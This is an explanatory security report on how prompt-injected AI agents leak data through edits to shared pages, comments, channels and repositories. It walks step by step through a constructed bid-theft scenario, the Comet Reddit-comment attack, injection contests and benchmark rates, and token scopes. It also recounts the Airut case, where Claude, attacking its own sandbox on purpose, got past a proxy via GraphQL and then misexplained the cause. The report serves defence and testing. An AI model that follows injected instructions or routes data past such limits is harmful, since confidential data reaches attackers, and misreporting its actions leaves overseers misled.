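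According to Atlassian's *What can guests see and do in Confluence?*, a guest can by default open everything in the assigned space. Suppose the furniture maker kept its records in Confluence and made a sawmill a guest in a space for deliveries. If an agent saved its comparison of the bids in that space, the sawmill could read it, although nobody had chosen to share it.

On Notion's Enterprise plan, if the workspace owner has stopped members from inviting guests, anyone a member invites to a page joins the workspace as a member instead. Members can open every page in a default teamspace, an area that everyone in the workspace belongs to, so a setting that seems to restrict outsiders can give one of them much wider access.

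Folders cause a similar problem in Google Drive. Since 22 September 2025, according to Pima Community College's *Google Drive Sharing Permissions Changes* (2025), users have not been able to give someone less access to a file than that person has to its folder. Files added later also inherit the folder's access. To keep a file from people who can open the folder, the user has to move it elsewhere or create a limited-access folder for it.

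Atlassian's *Add or Remove Page Restrictions* explains that limits on who can view a Confluence page also apply to the pages beneath it. Those limits don't apply to public links, so a manager who restricts a whole section of the wiki may leave a page in it open to anyone who has its link.

A page's audience can also grow after the page is created. When a Google user shares a file with a chat group, people who join the group later can open the file. After someone publishes a Google document to the web, Google automatically adds later changes to the published version, usually within minutes, unless the user turns this off. Notion Sites also update automatically, and publishing a page publishes its subpages by default, according to Fruition's *Publish a Notion Site*, a copy of Notion's help text. An agent's edit can therefore appear on a page that a colleague published a year ago and forgot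 about.

Sometimes an edit changes who can read a page. On Notion's Business and Enterprise plans, a rule can give whoever is named in a field of a database page, such as "assignee", access to that page. Notion suggests this for contractors who should see only their own tasks. If a hijacked agent added the sawmill's contact to that field on a page of rival bids, the request would look like an agent filling in a name, but the contact would gain access to the page and Notion would notify them by default.

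### One edit, step by step

Suppose the purchasing manager in the timber example keeps her workspace in Notion, and the dishonest sawmill's guest account can edit its own delivery page. The theft would go like this:

1. The agent reads the sawmill's bid, including the hidden paragraph, and treats the paragraph as part of the manager's request.
2. It opens the other three bids, which the manager is entitled to read.
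3. It asks Notion to add the three prices to the delivery page. The request identifies the page and contains the text.
4. Notion checks whether the manager may edit that page. She may, so Notion saves the text.
5. A clerk at the sawmill opens the page and copies the prices.
6. The clerk deletes the prices.

The sixth step is possible because the sawmill can edit the page. If the manager opens the page that afternoon, she will see only delivery dates. An attacker who can only view the page has to leave the text there and hope nobody notices.

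The agent could also put the prices in a new page under the delivery page, where they would be less noticeable. The new page would inherit the delivery page's permissions, so the sawmill could open it without an invitation.

### Why an edit is quieter than an email

An email lists its recipients, so a careful user may notice a strange address before approving the email. To find out who could read a page edit, the user would have to open the page's sharing menu, and perhaps check its parent pages and the members of any group with access.

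The sawmill's visit to its delivery page looks as ordinary as the edit, because the furniture maker gave the sawmill access so that it would check the page. An investigator would therefore learn very little from finding that the sawmill had opened the page on Tuesday.

An attacker who can't open the page could try to have the agent share it, if the connector has a tool for that, but this would attract more attention. Confluence emails a space's administrators by default when someone turns on a public link in the space, and records the change in its audit log. Google emails the people a user shares a file with, unless the user unticks a box. Writing to a page that the attacker can already open triggers none of these notices.

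The products warn people about outsiders. Confluence labels guests, marks public pages while someone is editing them, and reminds users who publish in a shared space that guests are present. Notion shows the profile photos of people with access at the top of a page. Atlassian describes its warnings as part of the on-screen interface, so an agent working through a connector probably doesn't receive them. Even if it did, a hijacked agent might ignore them.

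This method is quiet, but it works in fewer cases than email. Attackers need access to a page in the workspace or a public page the agent can edit, whereas anyone with a mailbox can receive an email. The stolen text also stays on a service the victim controls, so staff can find it and cut off access, though they can't take back what someone has already copied.

### Version history keeps the deleted text

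All three products keep earlier versions of a page so that users can undo mistakes. After a theft, anyone who can open the history can still read the stolen text there.

According to Notion's *Delete & restore content*, Notion records a version every ten minutes while somebody is editing and once more two minutes after the last edit. If Notion treats an agent's edits like a person's, prices that stay on the page for a few minutes will probably enter the history. Anyone who can edit the page, including the sawmill, can open its history, so the sawmill could still read the prices after a manager notices and deletes them.

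| Notion plan | How far back users can view a page |
|---|---|
| Free | 7 days |
| Plus | 30 days |
| Business | 90 days |
| Enterprise | No limit |

Google also hides the history from people who can't edit a file. Confluence seems more open. Nicholls (2025) asked about a public space in *How do you restrict access to "Version History" for anonymous users?*, and another user replied that it did not look possible. The reply came from a volunteer and is more than a year old, so an administrator should check this by opening the space without logging in.

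Removing stolen data from a document's version history can be awkward. In Confluence, staff with the right permission can delete a single version of a page. Atlassian's *Allow removal of page version history for Space Administrators* recorded in 2013 that customers who wanted this mostly needed to remove confidential information. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* describes an option, available for some files, that deletes the chosen version and every older one, which would also delete legitimate drafts.

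Deleting the whole page may not help at first either. Notion keeps deleted pages in its trash for 30 days by default, and says that anyone who had access to a page can find and recover it there. The manager should therefore remove the sawmill's access before deleting anything. She also has to check the subpages, because moving a shared Notion page into her private section removes other people's access to that page but not to the pages beneath it. In Confluence, if somebody turns a public link back on after it was turned off, the old address works again for everyone who kept it.

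The version history is also useful evidence. Once the sawmill's clerk has deleted the prices, an earlier version may be the only place in the page where the manager can see what the agent wrote. On Notion's free plan, she has a week to look. Google occasionally merges revisions, so text that appeared only briefly may be hard to find in its version history.

### Comet and the Reddit reply

A browsing agent reads pages, clicks and types in the user's web browser, so it doesn't need a connector for each service. If the user has an account on a site with a comment box, the agent can write there.

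Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, includes an AI agent. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described in *Agentic Browser Security* how an attacker could turn that agent against its user. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own browsing agent.

In one demonstration, the instructions were in a public Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the discussion and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. Comet passed part of the page to its language model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent followed the comment's instructions.

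The user did nothing more after clicking the button. The agent opened their Perplexity account page and read their email address. It then started a new login with that address, using a slightly different form of Perplexity's URL so that the existing login didn't apply. Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password. The user was logged in to Gmail, so the agent opened the mailbox and read the password. It then posted the email address and the password as a reply to the attacker's comment.

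Chaikin and Sahib say that the attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. This is reasonable, but their demonstration ends with the reply. One-time passwords usually expire soon, so the attacker would have to act quickly, and another reader of the discussion could use the password first. As in GitLost, a notification of the reply would help the attacker. Brave published one demonstration and did not say how often the attack failed.

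Browsers have long prevented code on one website from reading a user's data on another. That rule didn't stop the Comet attack, because the agent moved between sites as the user would, with the user's logins. A user who asks for a summary has no reason to expect the browser to open their email or post a comment, since the task requires neither.

Perplexity received the report on 25 July 2025 and made a first fix two days later. Brave tested again the next day and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the attack appeared to be patched, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added a note saying that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again. Chaikin and Sahib's post doesn't describe what Perplexity changed or record a complete fix. Comet may well have changed since, so the demonstration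 is weak evidence about the current version.

Chaikin and Sahib recommend that a browser ask the user before any action that affects security or privacy, such as sending an email. To stop the Comet attack at its last step, the browser would have to treat posting a public comment as equally sensitive. They also suggest separating the agent's powers from everyday browsing, and ask why a browser needs to open the user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. This separation would have stopped the attack earlier, because a summariser confined to the page couldn't have collected a password.

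Brave later reported similar flaws in other products. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Brave's own account, Sahib writes that these flaws showed Comet was not an isolated case and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

### Has anyone stolen data through a wiki page?

The Comet demonstration shows that a hijacked agent can take private data from one service and post it in a public comment on another. The sawmill theft is a constructed example, but it resembles the attacks on ServiceNow, Supabase and Google Calendar. In each of those attacks, the agent copied private information into a record that an attacker could open, at least in some configurations. None of them used a wiki page or a shared document.

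The theft is still likely to work. A workspace that checks only the manager's right to edit the delivery page would accept the agent's change, just as ServiceNow accepted the edit in Costello's test. According to the companies' documentation, people with access to a page see later edits to it, so an attacker with access could then read the stolen data.

The agent's behaviour is less certain. For the attack to work, it has to follow the hidden instruction, find the delivery page and have a connector that can edit it. Finding the page should be easy, because the sawmill knows its title. A model might refuse to put one supplier's prices on another supplier's page, or it might see this as part of the bid comparison the manager asked for.

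An organisation could use invented prices in a test workspace to check whether a hijacked agent would copy confidential bids to a page that an attacker can read. One account would own the bids, and a second, with guest access to only that page, would supply a bid containing the malicious instructions. The test would need many runs. After each run, the testers should check what the guest can see on the page and in its history.

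## How often agents comply in tests

The test with invented bids would show whether a guest could hijack one agent in one workspace. Researchers have run much larger tests on simulated mailboxes, web pages and office software. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Published rates run from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model, because the tests differ in what counts as a success, who writes the attacks, and whether attempts or tasks are counted.

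### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used test. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The user tasks are ordinary errands in a simulated office workspace, bank, travel service and Slack. Each security case combines a user task with an attacker's goal, which the testers plant in something the agent reads while doing the task. They score separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted, because an agent that refuses everything would resist every attack but be of no use.

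AgentDojo's attacks follow a few fixed templates, so a developer can train a model to recognise them without making it resist other attacks. The benchmark also lacks parts of real systems, so it missed most of the attacks that worked in Isbarov and colleagues' live GitHub tests.

### A contest to forge an email

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that Microsoft researchers and partners ran to collect more varied attacks. Each contestant wrote an email to a simulated user, whose assistant could read the mailbox and send messages. The user then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. A contestant won a level if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the assistant called its email tool with the exact address and text the organisers had set.

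At most levels, the forged message contained only one fixed word, so the contest tested whether a stranger could make an agent write to an address the stranger chose. The hardest level was closer to real theft because the agent also had to find a profit forecast in another email and include it.

The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different texts. About 29,000 of these texts (14%) made the assistant call the tool correctly, and about 3,000 (1.4%) also got past the defences. Blunt instructions were more likely to make the assistant act, but the defences were also more likely to catch them. Text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks, because many read like ordinary office mail, such as one successful entry in which a stressed colleague promised pizza in return for a favour.

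Contestants had some advantages over a real attacker. They knew which defences they faced, learned which steps each attempt had completed, and weren't penalised for failing. However, they couldn't see the assistant's replies and didn't know the exact name of its email tool.

The contest used two models that are now old, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. The organisers later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 32% on Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist injections. In earlier tests, attacks on SecAlign had succeeded less than 5% of the time. The replay rates are much higher than the 14% in the contest, presumably because the replayed attacks had already worked.

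### Why a low rate can still mean a high risk

In a later contest, success rates depended heavily on whether they were measured per attempt or per scenario. The security firm Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

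An attacker needs only one success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 200 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table gives this chance for other rates, including the lowest and highest from the contest.

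| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't. The all-or-nothing results in Isbarov and colleagues' GitHub tests suggest that sending the same text again may achieve little.

Some targets are also much harder than others. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios if spread evenly. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, only about seven scenarios would have gone unbroken, but 24 did. Contestants chose their own targets, so uneven effort may explain part of the difference. Still, an attacker could fail 200 times against a harder target, while a few attempts might be enough against an easier one.

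Attackers also learn, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of the study's 41 scenarios. An attacker with such a template is much more likely to succeed than the average contestant.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers then tried a selection of attacks on each model. A single attempt produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. At 3.4% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have succeeded only about 30% of the time, so the attacker's collection of proven attacks matters more than the average rate.

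An attacker can practise on a copy of the agent, as Noma could have done with GitHub's workflows, and send the target only an attack that worked on the copy. This avoids sending 200 hostile emails, which a defender might notice. The attack may still fail. When Gray Swan's team replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, about half or more worked again.

Gray Swan's rates are in some ways higher than a real attacker could expect, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one turn with the agent. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, and reasoning may help a model resist.

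For data theft, the rates may instead be too low. For an attack to count as successful in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it in its final reply to the user. A thief who has already received an email doesn't need the agent to hide the theft. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only about a quarter of the cases where it carried it out, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

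### The same leak, worded as routine

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much an attack's wording matters when the attacker's goal stays the same. Their agent held a made-up secret and had instructions to send it only to one trusted server. The user asked it to summarise a web page that contained instructions to send the secret elsewhere. The agent could take one action, either posting data to an address or finishing with a message. The posting tool only recorded the request, so nothing left the researchers' computer. For each trial they also ran the task with a clean page, and they counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the hostile one.

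Researchers first tried ten overt kinds of attack, such as direct orders, hidden text and false claims of urgency. They then expanded one of the ten into eight versions, most of which presented the leak as a routine technical step or made the attacker's server look like the trusted one.

| Model | Overt attacks that worked | Reworded attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
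| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 26% | 27.5% |

Only GPT-4o resisted all ten overt kinds of attack, but two of the reworded versions, which asked for the same leak, worked on it every time. One of these two also worked every time on GPT-4o mini, while the other never did, so a wording that works on one model may fail on a closely related one.

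The averages depend on which wordings the researchers wrote. When they rephrased one successful version five ways, success on GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. They calculated that an attacker who picked three of the five at random would have about a 96% chance of at least one successful trial. They also wrote 13 new pages with innocent-sounding requests that presented the secret as some other routine value, but GPT-4o leaked nothing in 130 trials.

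When Rahman and Kim removed a model's rule about secrets, reworded attacks worked 38.1% of the time, against 31.9% with the rule in place, a difference smaller than the variation between identical runs. The rule was barely affecting the model, so the attacks probably didn't work by persuading the model to break it. The model apparently followed the web page's text as part of its task. No reworded attack worked under a stricter rule that forbade passing on the secret "in any form", but 48.8% worked under a version that listed particular methods and left out that phrase.

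*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found a similar increase in compliance without rewording the request. When a web page told agents to upload a file of secrets, the plain command worked 0% to 2% of the time on most models. Adding a fabricated justification raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

Rahman and Kim also tested some of their pages on the ChatGPT product, which didn't reveal the secret in any of the 48 valid trials. This suggests that the finished product has some protection that the bare model lacks, but the researchers couldn't identify it. The result doesn't cover agents with write tools, because these trials checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply to the user.

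### What makes an injected request hard to spot

The same sentence in an email can be a legitimate instruction or an attack, depending on what the user asked for. If a report ends with a request to send it to a certain address, an agent asked to summarise the report should only mention the request, but an agent asked to follow the report's instructions should send it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies attacks by their relation to the user's task and the surrounding system as well as by their text.

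Their classification has nine yes-or-no distinctions. Three of them are especially relevant to stolen data:

- whether the attack concerns the same topic as the user's task;
- whether it adds an action or only changes the content of an action that the user wanted;
- whether the agent can still finish the user's task.

A hijacked agent that copies the attacker in on an email the user asked for stays on topic, calls only the expected tool and finishes the task, so a check for unexpected actions wouldn't detect the attack. Chang and colleagues classify Invariant Labs' GitHub exploit as also staying on the user's topic and leaving the user's task intact, though in that case the agent did take extra actions.

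They then tested whether older benchmarks miss attacks of this kind. They took the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting, picked one attack at random for each, and gave them to GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model. None of the attacks worked, and the model completed every user task. The researchers had another model rewrite each case so that the attack stayed on the user's topic, changed only the content of an expected action or reply, and took effect only under a stated condition. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded.

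The sample is small, and the researchers chose Luna partly because it had a perfect score on the original cases, so its score could only stay the same or fall. The 17.5% also covers all attacker goals, not just leaks. But the comparison shows that a model can obey 0% of the attacks in an old test and still obey others on the same tasks. Chang and colleagues found that 19 of the 144 possible pairs of attack properties did not appear in any test case across nine benchmarks.

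### Always-on agents and Google Workspace

The simulated agents in these tests usually have a few tools and one short job. Some people now run what researchers call Claw-like agents, such as OpenClaw, which stay on permanently and can access their users' files, passwords and online accounts. Niu and colleagues built a test for these agents, SafeClawArena, with 406 tasks, and ran it on three agent platforms with five models each. They used the real platform software but replaced Google Workspace with a simulation that recorded every call to 16 services, including Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar. Before each run, they put marked fake credentials in the agent's files to trace where the credentials ended up.

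Overall success rates ranged from 20% to 70%. This range doesn't measure how often agents obey injected text, because the test covers many kinds of attack, including hostile add-ons that never involve the language model.

The 22 tasks that Niu and colleagues call outbound exfiltration contain no injected instructions. The user asks the agent to send an email, upload a file or create a document, and the agent includes credentials it should have left out. These tasks measure carelessness of the kind that led to the accidental leak of screenshots to public GitHub repositories. Other tasks test hijacking. In 26 of them, a message or document in the simulated Google account pushes the agent to reveal credentials. In another 20, the user asks for a draft, and a note in a document prompts the agent to send it. A further 20 use a forged office procedure to get credentials into a reply.

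The table compares OpenClaw with SeClaw, a variant with extra security, on the two groups that contain these tasks.

| Model | Data-flow tasks (146): OpenClaw | Data-flow tasks: SeClaw | Injected documents (100): OpenClaw | Injected documents: SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 30.1% | 65% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 14.4% | 61% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 50.0% | 67% | 73% |
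| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 41.1% | 58% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 17.1% | 17% | 23% |

SeClaw helped the two GPT models a great deal but made the other three worse on both groups. Niu and colleagues attribute some of this to the form of SeClaw's tools. On OpenClaw, a model could write a notification in its own words, without the credential. SeClaw's notification tool had a message field, and some models put the real credential there.

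These rates don't show how often an attacker would get the data. In the data-flow tasks, a credential counts as leaked if it appears in any of several unauthorised places, some of which an outsider may not be able to read, such as the agent's reply to its own user or a log on the user's machine. The injected-document group also includes attacks that only change a decision or delete the wrong file. To measure theft through writing, a test would have to count only the credentials that reached a place the attacker could read.

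### Developers' figures and older models

Developers also commission their own tests. Anthropic reported one in August 2026 in which all 720 attacks on its coding agent failed. This is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which would give an attacker with 200 independent attempts a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. If the attempts were divided evenly among the three models tested, the upper limit for each model is about 1.2%. A result for a coding agent is also weak evidence about the same model connected to a mailbox or a shared workspace. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks succeeded least often in coding scenarios, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% against agents using other tools.

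OpenAI and Anthropic staff helped write up that contest, and the organisers gave each participating company the attacks used on its models. Developers can train later models on these attacks, which is useful for security but makes them a weaker test of those models.

Newer models often resist attacks better, but not always. When Gray Swan's team replayed a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But when Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote 500 new attacks using a list of techniques from their contest, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on the earlier GPT-5.2, perhaps because GPT-5.4-mini is a small model. A rate measured on GPT-4o is therefore almost useless for predicting the rate on a model released two years later. The GPT-4o results do show that a model can refuse a blunt request and obey the same request in other words, and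 the results for GPT-5.6-Luna suggest that newer models still have a milder form of this weakness.

Low compliance rates on old attacks can't show that a new model is safe, because attackers can write new ones. In a fairer test, skilled people would have time to attack the new model itself, set up with the tools and data it will have in use, and would report how many attempts they made on each target.

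Old test results can also apply to agents still in use. In Isbarov and colleagues' 2026 tests, the Cline agent that listed private repositories used GPT-4o mini, a model then about two years old.

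## Why write permissions do not say who will read

Some injected instructions get past even the most resistant models, so the damage depends on what a hijacked agent's permissions let it do. An organisation sets many of those permissions through the scopes on the agent's token. Each scope permits one kind of action on one kind of object, such as sending email or editing pages. But whether a write leaks data depends on who can read the particular page, thread or file it changes, now or later.

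The furniture maker's purchasing agent needs permission to edit pages in the firm's workspace. It uses that permission to put the four bids on an internal comparison page, as the manager asked. If a hidden instruction makes it put the bids on the sawmill's delivery page, it uses the same permission, and the request differs only in the page it names. The manager could block the agent from the delivery page, but then it couldn't update the delivery dates.

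### What a token can limit on six platforms

Tokens can now restrict actions much more precisely. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained personal access tokens to improve on its older "classic" tokens, which could open every private repository their owner could open and never had to expire. The new tokens offered more than 50 separate permissions, each of which could be set to no access, read, or read and write. A developer could create a token that could only read issues.

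The table shows how narrowly six platforms let someone limit write access. It draws on GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, Notion's *Connection capabilities*, Atlassian's *Jira scopes for OAuth 2.0 (3LO) and Forge apps* and Google's developer pages for Gmail and Drive.

| Platform | Permission for the write | Can it name the destinations? | Can it exclude those that outsiders read? |
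|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (fine-grained token) | Issues or pull requests, "read and write" | Yes, chosen repositories of one owner | No |
| Gmail | gmail.send | No | No |
| Slack | chat:write | Partly, because an app normally has to join a channel first | No |
| Notion | Insert content, update content or insert comments | Yes, chosen pages and everything beneath them | No |
| Google Drive | drive.file | Partly, only files used with the app, including new ones | No, and the app can change who reads them |
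| Jira | write:jira-work | No, the user's own permissions decide | No |

On GitHub and Notion, someone who knows which repositories or pages are visible to outsiders can leave them off the list of places the agent may write to. This protects the organisation only while that knowledge is correct and the agent has no work to do in those places.

Gmail offers less control, because none of the scopes that Google lists for it restricts the recipients. The gmail.send scope lets an app send email on the user's behalf, and gmail.compose, the scope for managing drafts, also permits sending. A connector that saves drafts for a person to send is therefore safe only because it has no sending tool, and anyone who obtained its token could send mail.

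Jira's write:jira-work scope covers the broad category "Create and manage issues". According to Atlassian's documentation, scopes never override the user's own permissions, so an administrator has to narrow access in the user's account. Myts (2024), in *How can i configure an access for specific project in jira*, asked how to limit a connection to one project and got no answer, which is only weak evidence that scopes can't do this but fits the scope list. Jira also has more detailed scopes. When Mir (2026), in *API Scopes*, asked what an app needs in order to comment on tickets and change their status, a forum volunteer listed separate scopes for comments, tickets and status changes, none of which mentions a project.

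Slack's *chat:write.public scope* describes an extra permission that lets an app post in public channels it hasn't joined. These channels are open to everyone in the workspace, but not to the internet.

A few limits that depend on who will read the data exist outside the token. Slack administrators can block canvases (shared documents), files or lists in Slack Connect channels, which are shared between companies. Slack's list of error messages includes one for each of these blocks but none for a block on ordinary text, so the blocks wouldn't keep an agent from typing the bids into a message.

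### When the readers change afterwards

Months can pass between a person granting a permission, the agent using it, and somebody reading the result. When the agent writes, the service normally checks only the agent's rights.

If the user who added a connection to a Notion page loses the right to edit that page, the connection can then only read it. Notion describes no similar change when a page gains readers. A connection that could write to an internal page can still write to it after a colleague invites a supplier to view it.

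Even a credential that can write to only one destination doesn't determine who will read the messages there. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* describes a secret web address that posts to one channel, which the user picks when installing the app. A request to the address cannot choose another channel. Suppose the furniture maker's agent uses a webhook to post a daily summary of bids to a channel with three purchasing staff. One of them adds a sawmill's clerk to the channel to sort out a late order. The webhook's configuration hasn't changed, but the clerk can now read the next summary and can normally scroll back through the earlier ones. Webhooks can't delete messages, so a person would have to remove each summary by hand.

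An attacker could also exploit the same delay. They might plant instructions for the agent to write the stolen data into the draft of a catalogue that the firm will publish in June. When the agent writes the data, only staff can read the draft, so a check of its current readers would find nothing wrong. The data becomes public if whoever publishes the catalogue doesn't notice it, for instance because the agent put it in a caption or a hidden comment.

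An expiry date on the token, which GitHub strongly recommends for its classic tokens, limits how long a hijacked agent can keep writing. It has no effect on text the agent has already written, which stays in place and can be read by anyone who later gains access to the page.

### When a field in the request decides the readers

With some write tools, the agent chooses the readers each time by filling in a field. In an email the field is the recipient, and in a service desk comment it may be the setting that makes the comment an internal note or a reply to the customer. Slack's posting method requires a channel, and the same chat:write permission covers both a message to three colleagues and one to a channel shared with another company.

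Other fields are easier to overlook. A reply in a Slack thread normally appears only in that thread, but the reply_broadcast field also shows it in the main channel. Channel members can usually open the thread anyway, so this field mostly affects who notices the reply.

A Slack app can attach metadata to a message, which is structured data for other software to use, such as the number and title of a task. Slack warns that any app or user in the workspace can access this metadata, and the warning makes no exception for private channels. If that is literally true, everyone in the workspace can get the metadata of a message in a private channel, even if only five people can read its text. An employee who approves the message after checking its text and channel would miss stolen data in the metadata. The attacker would need an account or an app in the workspace, so this route suits an insider,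 or a contractor with a login, more than a stranger.

### Notifications and automatic copies

A write in one place can produce a copy somewhere else, with other readers. The agent may need no permission for the second place.

When an app shares a Google Drive file, Drive normally emails the new readers. The app can add its own plain-text message to that email, according to Google's *Method*, which documents how apps share files. An agent with access to Drive but no email tool could therefore share a harmless file with the attacker and put the rival bids in the message. The connector's developer can prevent this by leaving out the sharing tool or just its message field.

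Automation between products can have the same effect. Jira administrators can write rules that send Slack messages (Atlassian, *"Channel or user" option in the Send Slack message action doesn't work*). Suppose one team has a rule that posts the title of each new ticket to a Slack channel, and another team later gives an agent permission to create tickets. Neither team has made a mistake within its own product, but the agent, whose token covers only Jira, can now write messages that everyone in the channel can read.

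A service can keep the original access limits when it copies information elsewhere. GitHub's *Creating an issues only repository* describes keeping a project's code in a private repository and its issues in a separate one. If a programmer submits code to the private repository with a note that it fixes a particular issue, GitHub closes the issue and adds a reference to the code change. People without access to the private repository see the reference without the details. GitHub can do this because it stores both repositories and can check who is viewing the issue. Google, however, can't control who reads an email once Drive has sent it.

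### Destinations that the agent creates

Even if an administrator reviews every page and repository an agent can write to, the agent may still be able to create new ones. The coding agents that leaked screenshots did so by accident, through public repositories they had created.

Pyry Haulos's *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* lists the power to create repositories as a weakness of personal access tokens, because a hijacked agent could create a public repository and fill it with private code. Haulos doesn't distinguish between classic and fine-grained tokens, but fine-grained tokens have a separate administration permission, so a careful user can probably withhold this power. He adds that the easiest token to get started with is also the least secure.

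Google recommends that Drive apps use the drive.file scope, which covers only the files a person uses with the app, over the drive scope, which covers all of that person's files. The narrower scope protects the rest of the person's Drive, but it still lets the app create files and change who can read them. Google's *REST Resource* states that a permission can go to a user, a group, a domain "or the world". A hijacked agent that can read the user's mailbox could therefore use drive.file to put data from it into a new file and open the file to everyone.

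Slack can also add a destination. If an app gives a person's user ID as the channel, Slack opens a direct conversation with that person when none exists, provided the app has permission to message them.

Atlassian's MCP server had no scope for creating Jira projects. A customer who used it to connect Claude to Jira asked Atlassian to add one, because its absence blocked a core part of their company's internal tooling. Without that scope, a hijacked agent using the server is limited to existing projects, and an administrator has at least had the chance to decide who can read those.

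### Airut and the issue on a third repository

Many services let any account post publicly, on the assumption that a person is using it. If an agent's GitHub account can post publicly, every public project that accepts bug reports is a possible destination for stolen data.

Haulos discovered this in Airut, a system he develops that lets people assign work to Claude Code by email or Slack. He wanted the agent to turn an emailed request into a pull request without leaking anything. He put a proxy, a program that relays and inspects the agent's traffic, between the agent and the internet. The agent held only a stand-in for its real credential, so a thief who took the stand-in couldn't use it elsewhere. The proxy also removed any credential it didn't expect, so an attacker couldn't make the agent upload files to the attacker's own account.

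The agent acted as a GitHub App, with an identity separate from any person's account. Airut created a token for it that covered two repositories, airut and sandbox-action. The proxy also enforced this limit by checking the address of each request.

This check worked for only one of GitHub's two interfaces for programs. Each repository has its own address in the REST interface, so the proxy could identify the repository from the address. GraphQL requests all go to the same address, and the repository appears only inside the request. Airut's proxy let all GraphQL requests through because blocking them would have broken GitHub's command-line program, which uses GraphQL for routine tasks such as listing pull requests.

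Haulos had Claude attack the sandbox every night. After several rounds, Claude used GraphQL to open issue 67 on a third repository, "website". The proxy would have blocked a REST request to do the same.

Claude's explanation of the result was wrong. It reported that the organisation had installed the App on all its repositories, so GraphQL could read and write any of them. Haulos found that the token was limited to two repositories. The website repository was public, and GitHub lets any authenticated user, including an App, open issues on public repositories. If Claude had been right, a hijacked agent could also have read the organisation's other private code. On Haulos's explanation, it could read only the private code he had given it, but it could publish that code on a page he had never approved.

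An administrator would have had trouble predicting from GitHub's documentation that an App with a token for two repositories can write to a third. GitHub's page on personal tokens states that only classic tokens can write to public repositories belonging to strangers, while every fine-grained token can read all public repositories. A 2023 GitHub announcement said that Apps acting for a user could read public resources through GraphQL even where nobody had installed them. Neither page suggests that Apps have this write access. The page on personal tokens also contradicts Haulos's claim that GitHub lets any valid token open issues on public repositories.

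His test also doesn't show that the token could post on a stranger's project, because the website repository belonged to his own organisation, which had installed the App. Trying to open an issue on an unrelated public repository would show whether it could. An attacker after Airut's data wouldn't need that ability, since anyone could already read the issues in the website repository.

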